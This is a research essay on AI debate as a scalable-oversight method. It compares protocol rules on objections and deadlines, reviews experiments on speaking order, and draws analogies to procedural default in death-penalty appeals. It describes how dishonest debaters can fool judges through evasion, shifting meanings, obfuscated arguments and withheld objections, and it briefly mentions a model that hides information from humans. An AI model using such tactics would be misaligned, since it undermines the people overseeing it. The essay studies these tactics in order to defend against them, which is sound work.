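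An AI critic can often read 60 items quickly, so flooding is mainly a problem for the judge. The proposer could put the full list in the shared pool and show the judge only the three weaknesses it considers most serious. If the critic found a clearly worse one among the other 57, the judge could treat it as concealed. The judge would only have to compare two weaknesses, with a debater arguing for each.

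*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests that debaters could also save space by making high-level claims instead of only pointing to individual facts. The proposer could claim that none of the other 57 weaknesses lets anyone open a file without permission. The critic would win by naming one that does.

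## Which AI debate protocols already contain rules like these?

Several AI debate protocols already rely on procedural rules like these. One such rule lets a critic win by naming a single exception to the proposer's claim. Others set deadlines for objections or attach consequences to silence. These rules seem to have come from experiments and complexity theory rather than from the study of courts.

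### Concede or challenge

*Writeup*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who found the problem confusing. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

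At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one often escaped by ignoring questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then changed the subject with a new question.

Barnes and colleagues therefore tried a stricter format, in which every round has the same steps:

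1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Both simultaneously object to any parts of the other's argument, in another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left, or after a maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

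As in other simultaneous formats, a debater can still make a new argument in the last permitted round. By then the debate is about one small claim, so the judge is more likely to notice if an objection is false.

The format is stricter about objections held in reserve. Once the debate moves to one objection, the debaters drop the others, so a critic can't later raise one it held back in the first round. This is much like issue preservation in court, except that the debate judge also draws a conclusion from silence. If the debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection, the judge must assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded if debated, and that no obvious objection to any other claim would have succeeded. Courts don't infer from silence that there was no error. In Olano's case, the presence of the alternate jurors was still an error, although nobody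 had objected in time.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong, because a debater decides whether to object based on its chance of winning. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance, for example, gains by making any objection that has a better chance than that. A debater that is ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose a critic has a 60% chance of winning and knows of a true objection that the judge would accept with probability 55%. If the critic raises it and the proposer challenges it, that objection may decide the whole debate, and the critic's chance falls to 55%. The critic therefore stays silent, and the judge wrongly assumes that it had no good objection.

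The assumption about conceded objections can fail too. If conceding an objection lowers a proposer's chance of winning only from 90% to 85%, the proposer will concede even if it would win an argument about that objection 80% of the time. A judge can avoid both mistakes by treating silence as courts do. The silent debater loses the objection, but the judge doesn't take the silence as evidence that the argument is sound.

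*Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes two later additions to the rules. The first deals with a form of stalling in which the dishonest debater kept steering the debate back to the same question. A debater that wants to choose the subject of the next round must give up a small part of its score, and the debate ends if neither is willing to. The second helps against a set of true claims that together suggest something false. The honest debater can make the next round about which answer the claims support, without calling any of them untrue.

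### Questioning a saved copy

The short statements made it easier to shift positions. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

The water level doesn't change, because the iceberg weighs almost the same without the air and so pushes aside almost the same amount of water. The argument sounds right because "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air together. Once the air has gone, the ice alone takes up more room under the water than it did before, but no more than the ice and air took up together. The dishonest debater can say it meant the ice alone if the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, and the whole iceberg if the honest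 debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. It is hard to explain this trick to a judge in 250 characters.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent wrote the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice:

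| The copy's usual answer | What the honest debater does next |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water doesn't mean a greater total displacement |
| The ice and the air | Attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and doesn't sink |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge that the opponent is being evasive |

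A deposition serves a similar purpose in a lawsuit. Before the trial, a lawyer questions a witness under oath while a court reporter records the answers. If the witness gives a different account at trial, the lawyer can read the earlier answer aloud so that the jury hears both versions.

It is easier to get a definite answer from a saved copy than from a witness. A witness has usually prepared with a lawyer and may guess a question's purpose, and the opposing lawyer has to think of the questions before the trial begins. In an AI debate, the critic can wait to see how the argument develops and then question a copy saved before those developments.

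This advantage may be too great. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater can repeat a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest debater gives a clumsy answer 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one clumsy answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers could prevent this. In a version for human teams, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate stands in for the saved copy. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post raised a similar worry about this version, that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would answer differently.

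In the software debate, the critic could question a copy of the proposer saved after its first turn. It might ask whether a user could still open a file at 12:05 if an administrator revoked their access at noon. If the copy says yes, it has admitted the ten-minute gap, and if it says no, the critic can attack that answer as false. Either way, the proposer can no longer change what "keeps access rights current" means.

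Cross-examination exposes inconsistent answers, so it helps less with the failed trial, which a copy willing to lie can deny every time.

It is also unclear what debaters would learn from training under this rule. Barnes and colleagues compare the situation to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Each player wants its partner, but not its opponents, to predict its move. Barnes and colleagues therefore think the debate game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

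### One step decides the debate

The OpenAI rules allow as many objections as fit in the space, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the critic only one. In the simplest version of its protocol, the proposer writes out every step of its work, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the proposer wins.

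This can save the judge a great deal of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the proposer reports the results of about a million (2²⁰) elementary logical operations, each with two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation the critic named, one for the proposer's result and two for the inputs, or 23 bits in all.

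The judge accepts all the other steps without checking them. This is reasonable because a wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step, and a critic that repeats the work will find it. The critic wins by naming that step and loses if it says nothing, so a silent critic has probably found no mistake. Silence is weaker evidence under the OpenAI instruction, because a critic that is ahead may not want to risk its lead by objecting.

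The inference still depends on the critic trying to win. Buhl and colleagues describe a model that gives up reward to keep humans from learning certain things, and that model would also stay silent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to steps that depend on human judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, in which the proposer must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the proposer estimates the probability that a person would see such a flaw, say three quarters. A random draw with that probability then decides whether the study counts as flawed. Each debater supplies part of the randomness, so neither can rig the draw. The critic can challenge the estimate by halting the debate at this step. Human raters then look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough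 to three quarters. If the critic lets the step pass, it can't come back to it later.

This is about as strict as an objection rule can be, because the critic must object immediately, name the step and stake the whole debate on it. One advantage over the courts' deadlines is that a critic that can object only once has no reason to raise every weak point it can think of. But a critic that halts the debate at a correct step will usually lose, even if the next step is wrong.

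In this version, the debater with the right answer wins at least 60% of the time, and the designer can raise that figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The honest debater needs not much more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this under several assumptions:

- The proposer can write out a complete argument that a patient human could have checked in full.
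- Both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.
- The human judgements are themselves sound. What happens when people are wrong about some kinds of step is an open question.
- The final answer doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in human judgement. If the probability of every judgement moved by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would move by at most *K* points, for some modest number *K*.

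The number of human ratings the judge needs depends on *K*, not on the length of the argument. But even with *K* = 1, the figures in the published proof come to about 20 million ratings for the one disputed step. A proof designed to keep the number down would presumably need far fewer.

Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust the proposer's output without a human check whenever the critic doesn't object. In the software debate, the critic's silence would then be enough for the company to adopt the change. The critic can object only to mistakes in carrying out the instructions, so if these don't tell the proposer to report failed trials, the critic can't object when the proposer omits one. Holland and colleagues point out more generally that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present.

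### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes came across a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was flawed but couldn't say which step was wrong.

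This is an obfuscated argument, and it defeats any rule that requires a specific objection by a deadline. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the critic could reliably tell which, it could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently.

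Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the proposer picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: *A* is true, and *A* implies *F*. In formal logic, exactly one of these claims is false: the second if *A* is true, since a true statement can't imply a false one, and the first if *A* is false. When neither debater knows whether *A* is true, neither knows which claim to attack. The proposer can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a critic that picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

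If the judge relaxed the rule and let the critic win by showing that there is probably a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge couldn't tell the flawed argument from the correct one, because nearly every step they might check would be correct in both. Length wouldn't help either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and honest arguments on the same questions could reach about 30 claims before they were half finished.

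Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem, because the saved copy can't locate the mistake either. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the proposer write everything out, so that the critic can check every step. This limits the argument to a length that the debaters can write and read. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could probably verify an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes didn't matter. Two later protocols use robust arguments.

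### Making the proposer find the mistake

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol in which the critic no longer has to name the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), after three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft. The critic, or "estimator", only gives a probability for each of the proposer's claims. The proposer must then pick a claim and state whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and the proposer gets a larger reward the further off the critic was.

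Suppose the proposer splits a false conclusion into ten claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The critic can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick a true claim, and the proposer then earns little because the critic's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the proposer splits that claim into ten in the same way, the critic's error in the next round is about one percentage point.

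A dishonest critic can misuse this against an honest proposer. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It can then reject the conclusion completely, even though its probability for each claim is off by only 10 percentage points. The judge can't distinguish this case from an obfuscated argument, so the honest proposer earns little too.

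An honest proposer does better if its argument can survive some mistakes. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. To reject it, the critic has to treat at least a sixth of all the studies as wrong. Even if the critic spreads that doubt evenly over the favourable studies, its probability for each is off by 25 percentage points, an error large enough for the honest proposer to point out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable and measure its stability with a number, ρ. If the probability of each claim changes by at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. In this example, ρ is 4.

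The protocol also has a rule against the critic shifting positions. In every round, the critic's probability for the claim under debate should match what its probabilities for the supporting claims imply. If they don't match, the proposer earns a reward for predicting the direction of the error. The possible rewards grow each round, and in the last round a human answer replaces the critic's estimates. A critic that misleads the judge early therefore loses more when the inconsistency is exposed than it gained before.

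An honest proposer is guaranteed a minimum average reward if it has a stable argument and can answer every question within it. The guarantee against a dishonest proposer is weaker. There is always a critic that does well on average over many questions, even if the arguments are obfuscated, but it may do badly on a particular question. The critic's strategy also depends on the proposer, so a developer would probably have to keep training the critic as the proposer changed. The computing power that the critic needs rises steeply with the number of claims in each round, *q*. One factor in the formula is 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

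The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning only by also rejecting true arguments that look the same. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

### Picking a claim at random

Li and colleagues also rely on stable arguments, but in their protocol the critic again chooses the claim. The proposer splits its conclusion into smaller claims and states which of them are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual claims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks one claim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a human checks the remaining claim.

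Suppose everyone agrees that a conclusion holds if most of 300 papers support it, and the proposer says that 200 do. If the conclusion is false, no more than 150 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 50 of the 200. A critic that picks one of the 200 at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim, even if it doesn't know which papers the proposer is wrong about.

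If the proposer instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and checking one at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. But the critic can calculate how sensitive the argument is to errors and object to that sensitivity by the deadline, even though it hasn't found a mistake.

A 1 in 4 chance is too low for one debate, so the designer repeats the debate. After 16 runs, the critic has caught a false claim with probability

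1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

If each debate has three rounds with the same 1 in 4 chance, the chance of reaching a false claim at the end is 1 in 64. The critic then needs 293 runs to be 99% sure of catching one. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 lowest-level claims it would have to check in a complete argument with 99 claims in each round.

Repetition gives the critic new chances without the judge having to allow late objections. A critic that picked a true claim in the first run picks again in the next, instead of asking the judge to reopen the first. The chance of catching a dishonest proposer is at least 1 in 4 in every run, even if the proposer changes its false claims between runs. The critic gains nothing by saving an objection for later, because no run depends on what happened in another.

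This model assumes that the human who checks the last claim is never wrong, so an honest proposer never loses a run and one loss is enough to reject the conclusion. If the human made a random mistake 1% of the time, an honest proposer would lose at least one of 16 runs about 15% of the time, and at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. The designer would then have to look at how often the proposer loses, which works well when a dishonest proposer is sure to lose a quarter of its runs, but much less well when it is sure to lose only 1 in 64.

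Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee covers the same kinds of problem, and the honest proposer still needs a stable argument and must be able to answer every smaller question. The debaters and the judge must also agree in advance on how the smaller claims combine, for example by majority vote. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can solve these problems with substantially fewer human answers.

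The software debate is a poor fit for this protocol. The change might be safe only if twelve separate parts of the program all handle revoked access correctly. If one part has a mistake, a random pick may have only a 1 in 12 chance of finding it. The critic would need 53 runs for a 99% chance of finding the mistake, when it could simply check all twelve parts. If the designer has set a strict limit on sensitivity, the proposer loses immediately, even if the change is safe. The proposer would do better to redesign the change so that every request goes through a single check of access rights, because its argument would then depend on one claim that the critic could examine directly.

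## What do experiments show about the order and timing of arguments?

Experiments suggest that speaking order often sways the judge, although the proofs behind these protocols assume that it doesn't. Some judges seem to favour the first speaker and others the second. The experiments are much less informative about deadlines, because in most of them the debaters had no reason to save an argument for later.

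### Human judges and the first speaker

Liu and colleagues at Brown University published a study in October 2026 in which two AI models debated who committed the crime in a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal, and the same side went first at every stage. Each of 369 people recruited online read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

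Across all the debates, the judges did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which means they chose the first speaker 59% of the time even when it was wrong. In the four debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, which 72 people judged, the judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

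The size of the order effect is uncertain, because there were only four stories and the speaking order never changed within a story. The table compares the judges with readers of the full story, who voted on each suspect's guilt on the website that published the mysteries, and with six AI models to which Liu and colleagues showed the debates.

| Story | True side spoke | Human judges who were right* | Website votes that called the culprit guilty | AI judges who were right** |
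|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 88% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% | 3 of 6 |

*Among the 242 judges who explained their verdict. **In the debate without rhetorical tricks.

The two stories in which the true side spoke second differ by 22 points, as much as the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. If order had no effect and some stories simply made for easier debates, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the true side spoke first in the two easiest. The published significance test gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the judges as independent even though they shared four stories.

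In the website votes, readers of the full text did slightly better on the stories where the true side spoke second, which suggests that those stories weren't just harder mysteries. But the debates may have presented the clues unequally. In the necklace story, the thief's heels had left marks in the carpet, and 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right. Judges cited physical evidence only three times in the two stories where the true side spoke second. A first-speaker advantage is therefore plausible, but Liu and colleagues would have needed to run each story in both orders to measure it.

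Liu and colleagues' main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using rhetorical tricks, is also relevant to timing. They created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal while leaving the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent therefore responded only to the plain argument, never to the jargon or the false dilemma. This is roughly the position of a debater whose opponent has the last word. The shift might be smaller if the opponent could point out the trick. It might also be smaller for typical tricks, because the study kept only those that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

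Every debate barred new evidence from rebuttals, so the closest comparison comes from the padded debates, in which one side's argument and rebuttal each gained an extra reason with its own facts. Verdicts moved 11.1 points towards that side, compared with 7.1 to 9.2 points for the other tricks. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the extra material wasn't confined to the rebuttal. The debaters also followed a plan that fixed the content of each turn almost sentence by sentence, so they couldn't have held an argument back for later even if that would have won the debate.

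### AI judges and the second speaker

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found the opposite effect with an AI judge. Four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably misuse. Each debater had three turns. Some debates were simultaneous, while in the sequential ones the second debater read the first one's turn before replying. Each of the six pairings of models produced 290 verdicts in the sequential format, and the second debater won significantly more than half of them in five pairings.

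Part of the second debater's advantage probably comes from the chance to reply. With three turns each, the second debater can answer all three of the opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two. But the first debater also had a handicap unrelated to timing. Before each sequential debate, it was given a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own and chose which position to defend. It often chose the position that seemed likely to please that judge. The judge that decided the debate was not given those views and was told only to be objective.

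The first debater therefore often argued against its own opinion to please a judge who didn't exist, and the second debater got the other position. Carro and colleagues found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. On each question, the judge chose the same position in about 86% of the sequential verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If first debaters tended to pick the position that the judge disliked, second debaters would have won many of these debates regardless of who spoke first. Assigning the positions at random would have removed the problem. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the second debater's advantage made verdicts less accurate.

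In Liu and colleagues' four debates without tricks, the six AI judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, while the human judges mostly preferred the first speaker. This fits the idea that AI judges lean towards the second speaker and people towards the first. But if each verdict were a coin flip, the first speaker would win nine or fewer about 15% of the time, and all 24 verdicts come from the same four stories.

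Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges in 2026, and avoided sequential debate because of their 2025 result. They had both debaters write simultaneously and swapped the order in which the arguments appeared, so their 507 human verdicts can't be used to measure the effect of speaking order. The study does give a reason not to assume that an order effect found with one judge will hold for another. Reading the debates raised the accuracy of the AI judge GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be chance.

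### Why the results conflict

In some experiments called debates, the AI models cooperate and there is no judge. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested groups of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, could change their answers at any time, and settled the final answer by majority vote. When the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group chose one of their two answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

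This first-speaker effect occurs because only the first message is independent, and all the later speakers write in response to it. When the strong model spoke last, it had already read two messages from copies of the same weaker model, which would often agree with each other. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable restored almost half of its lost influence, which suggests that it had been giving in to the others. A debater with an assigned side can't give in like this, so the result is a poor guide to debates before a judge.

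Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the opposite result. The models wrote their views independently, and the experimenters varied only the placement of the finished texts. The later views had more influence.

Changing the speaking order had different effects in these experiments. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the second speaker had more to reply to. Liu and colleagues' fixed plans removed most of that benefit, because even the rebuttals responded to a summary of the opponent's case that the researchers had prepared. That left mainly any advantage from being the first account the judge read. In Xu and colleagues' groups, the first speaker changed what everyone else wrote. The results could all be correct, and an AI debate with a human judge might have first-speaker and second-speaker advantages that partly cancel out.

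This means the same timing rule could correct one judge's bias and make another's worse. When the critic speaks last, a bar on late arguments counteracts the bias of an AI judge that gives too much weight to the last speaker. But if a human judge gives too much weight to the proposer's opening, the bar further weakens the critic, who is already at a disadvantage. The designer should therefore first measure the judge's preference by running the same debates in both orders.

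### More turns and newer arguments

Researchers studied the number of turns before they studied order. In 2022, debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, first with one turn and then with two. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where weaker judges who couldn't see the text did better when the debaters were more persuasive. They had both debaters write simultaneously and swapped the arguments' positions, which controlled for order without measuring its effect.

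Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind, with nine kinds of task and 128 questions for each. Neither changing the number of turns nor showing the judge the two answers in both orders had much effect. This is reasonable evidence that extra turns alone do little to help an AI judge, but it is weak evidence about withholding, because Kenton and colleagues prompted their debaters and did not train them.

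*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* came closest to comparing debates with and without a rule about new arguments. Four models held eight-turn debates on 71 motions in six languages, once with ordinary instructions and once with an instruction to add something new in every turn. Lai, the paper's author, measured repetition by comparing each argument with the most similar earlier one in the same debate. The instruction lowered the average similarity by only about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical. Lai checked the quality of the debates only in English and Chinese, and an AI judge found significantly better engagement and final arguments with the instruction only in English.

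A bar that exists only in the debaters' instructions might have a similarly weak effect, so a designer should plan to enforce it. Lai's similarity score would be a poor way to do so. When people labelled pairs of arguments as new or repeated, their labels correlated with the score at only 0.2, compared with 0.55 for an AI model that read both arguments. The score fails partly because a rebuttal repeats the claim it attacks. "The program does not wipe the stored copy" looks very similar to "the program wipes the stored copy", but it may be the most important new point in the debate.

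Removing late arguments could also make the rest of a debate harder to follow. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with those from a formula that lowers an argument's score when others attack it and raises it when others support it. With a plain prompt, the average correlation was 0.11. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 on short debates and 0.35 on longer ones. The models did worse when the order of the discussion was disrupted, so they probably relied on that order to work out which argument answered which. These models are now at least two generations old, and current ones may do better.

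### Testing a bar on late arguments

The missing comparison is between debates with and without a bar on late arguments. Researchers could run it on software changes like the one that stores users' access rights in memory. Half of the changes would be safe, and half would contain a flaw that the researchers had planted and confirmed. A proposer and a critic would debate each change over four turns, and the judge would decide whether to adopt it.

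The researchers would need to train separate debaters under each rule. One group would train with a judge that reads the whole last turn. The other would train with a filter that removes new objections from the last turn before the judge sees it. Each group should then debate both with and without the filter. Suppose the judge's accuracy came out like this:

| | Judge reads the whole last turn | Filter removes new objections |
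|---|---|---|
| Debaters trained without the bar | 70% | 63% |
| Debaters trained with the bar | 74% | 74% |

In this invented example, a researcher who only added the filter to existing debaters would see accuracy fall from 70% to 63% and conclude that the bar does harm. Accuracy falls because those critics have learned to save true objections for the last turn, where the filter deletes them. Critics trained with the bar raise their objections earlier, so the filter removes little. A developer who adopts the bar would also train debaters under it, so the relevant comparison for a developer is between 70% and 74%. If the debaters had not been trained to win, all four numbers might be about the same.

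Three more conditions would help to explain a difference:

- **An extra reply.** The critic may raise anything in its last turn, but the proposer gets another turn to answer. If this works as well as the bar, the problem was the missing answer and not the lateness.
- **A bar on new evidence only.** This is the rule that Liu and colleagues used. The critic could still draw a new conclusion from code that the judge has already seen.
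- **Random cuts.** The filter removes the same amount of text from the last turn, but chooses it at random. This shows how much of the effect comes from a shorter or more confusing transcript.

In every condition, the filter should let a critic repeat an objection that the proposer has ignored. Deleting the repetition would reward the proposer for evasion. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters that they could keep raising important unanswered objections. They also let judges decide when to end the debate, which would be a useful condition to add.

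The researchers should report accuracy separately for safe and flawed changes, since a bar could raise one and lower the other. They should also record when the critic first mentions the planted flaw in its private reasoning and when it first raises it in the debate. A gap between the two is the most direct sign of withholding, provided that the training doesn't reward or penalise the private text. The judge should also give a provisional verdict before the last turn, to show how often late arguments change a correct verdict to a wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a similar measure over whole debates. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after hearing a single adviser.

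The test would need about 1,250 debates in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. The debates should cover hundreds of different software changes, so that a few unusually easy ones can't decide the result, and the proposer should speak last in half of them. The researchers would also need several training runs under each rule, because two critics trained in the same way may behave differently. AI judges could handle most of the verdicts cheaply, but people should judge a smaller set of debates as well, because they may respond differently to speaking order than AI judges do.

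## What do these rules cost in true objections?

Nobody has measured how many true objections a bar on late arguments would exclude from AI debates. Courts have long excluded late objections, and some of the best data on what they exclude come from American death-penalty cases in which state prisoners ask federal courts to review their convictions, a procedure called *habeas corpus*. A federal court normally refuses relief on a claim that the prisoner "procedurally defaulted" by failing to raise it in the state courts as their rules required.

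A prisoner can lose a true claim by failing to raise it in time. Charles Noia was convicted of murder on the basis of a confession, and by the time his case reached the Supreme Court, everyone agreed the confession was involuntary. His two co-defendants had their convictions overturned on the same ground. Noia hadn't appealed in time because he feared that a new trial would end in a death sentence, and the state courts denied him relief. In 1963 the Supreme Court let him raise the claim anyway, under a lenient test that it later abandoned.

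### Claims that courts declined to consider

In *Too Late Not to Die*, Dame (2024) reviewed the federal cases of all 85 people whom states executed from 2017 to 2021. Federal courts found at least one defaulted claim in 74 of these cases. In at least 46 of the 74 (62.2%), they considered the merits of every defaulted claim anyway, usually by adding that the claim would have failed even if the prisoner had raised it properly. In 26 cases, or 30.6% of all 85, no federal court considered the merits of at least one defaulted claim before the execution. The records for the other two were incomplete.

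One of the 26 was Jack Harold Jones, who argued that his trial lawyers had failed to investigate his serious mental health problems or tell the jury about them. The federal court didn't consider whether this was true, because the claim was defaulted and the court held that having a bad lawyer in the later state proceedings did not excuse the default.

The 26 people had unexamined claims, some or all of which may have been false. Dame doesn't find that any state executed someone who had a good defaulted claim, and notes that prisoners in these cases often made many claims, some plainly hopeless. The sample also includes only people who lost, and they may have defaulted more often than other death row prisoners. On the other hand, Dame counted a claim as considered even if a court dismissed it in a passing remark, which is a weak test of whether the claim was true.

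An earlier study, *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts* (King, Cheesman and Ostrom, 2007), also included prisoners who won. It examined 368 death-penalty cases filed from 2000 to 2002 in the 13 federal districts with the most such cases. Judges found at least one claim defaulted in about 42% of them. The real share was probably higher, because some cases were still pending and the researchers didn't always record default when a judge gave several reasons for rejecting a claim. Prisoners won some relief in 33 cases, or 12.4% of those completed. In a separate sample of 1,986 completed cases without a death sentence, 13.3% included a ruling of default. The study also counted claims that a judge found defaulted but considered anyway, so its default figures don't show how many claims went unexamined.

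The rule can also take up more of a court's time than it saves. Dame describes a 60,000-word opinion in a Texas case with more than 65 claims. The judge worked out which claims were defaulted and why, then considered their merits as well. An AI judge could waste effort in the same way if it had to decide whether an objection was late even when the objection was clearly false.

### Claims that nobody made

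Neither study had an independent way to determine which claims were true. Garrett's *Judging Innocence* had better information because it covered the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after their convictions. Courts had issued written decisions in the appeals or later proceedings of 133 of them. In 40 of these cases (30%), at least one court said it relied on procedural grounds, and courts cited procedural default for 51 claims. These figures show that procedural rules hindered innocent prisoners, although an innocent prisoner can still make a false claim, for instance about how the court chose the jury.

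The rules were probably not the main obstacle. Courts reached the merits of 792 of these prisoners' claims and cited procedural grounds for 112. They often found an error harmless because the evidence of guilt looked strong, and only 18 of the 133 prisoners won a new trial that survived further appeal. Garrett compared the cases without a death sentence to similar rape and murder cases without DNA testing. Courts overturned convictions in 9% of the innocent prisoners' cases and 10% of the others. Admitting a late objection therefore helps only if the judge can recognise that it is true, which is a serious limitation when the judge is a weak AI model.

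Garrett's figures for default are probably too low. Courts reject many claims without explanation, and most of these prisoners pursued only a first appeal, which offers fewer opportunities to default.

Many of the prisoners never challenged the evidence that had wrongly convicted them, and a count of defaulted claims leaves out these missing objections. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict 79% of the 200, but only 29 of the 133 with written decisions made the usual constitutional argument that the police had suggested whom to identify, and all 29 lost on it. Forensic evidence had helped convict 57%, but nobody brought a federal claim that directly challenged it. Garrett suggests that prisoners may have lacked the resources for such challenges.

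The same problem would arise in AI debate. Suppose a critic debates 100 software changes that each contain one flaw. It finds 70 of the flaws before its first turn and another 15 before its last, but never finds the remaining 15. If the judge disregards new objections in the last turn, a log of excluded objections will contain 15 true ones, although the company has missed 30 flaws. A critic that earns nothing for late objections has no reason to keep searching after its first turn, so with further training it may stop finding the second group of flaws. The log would then contain fewer true objections, even though the company still missed 30 flaws.

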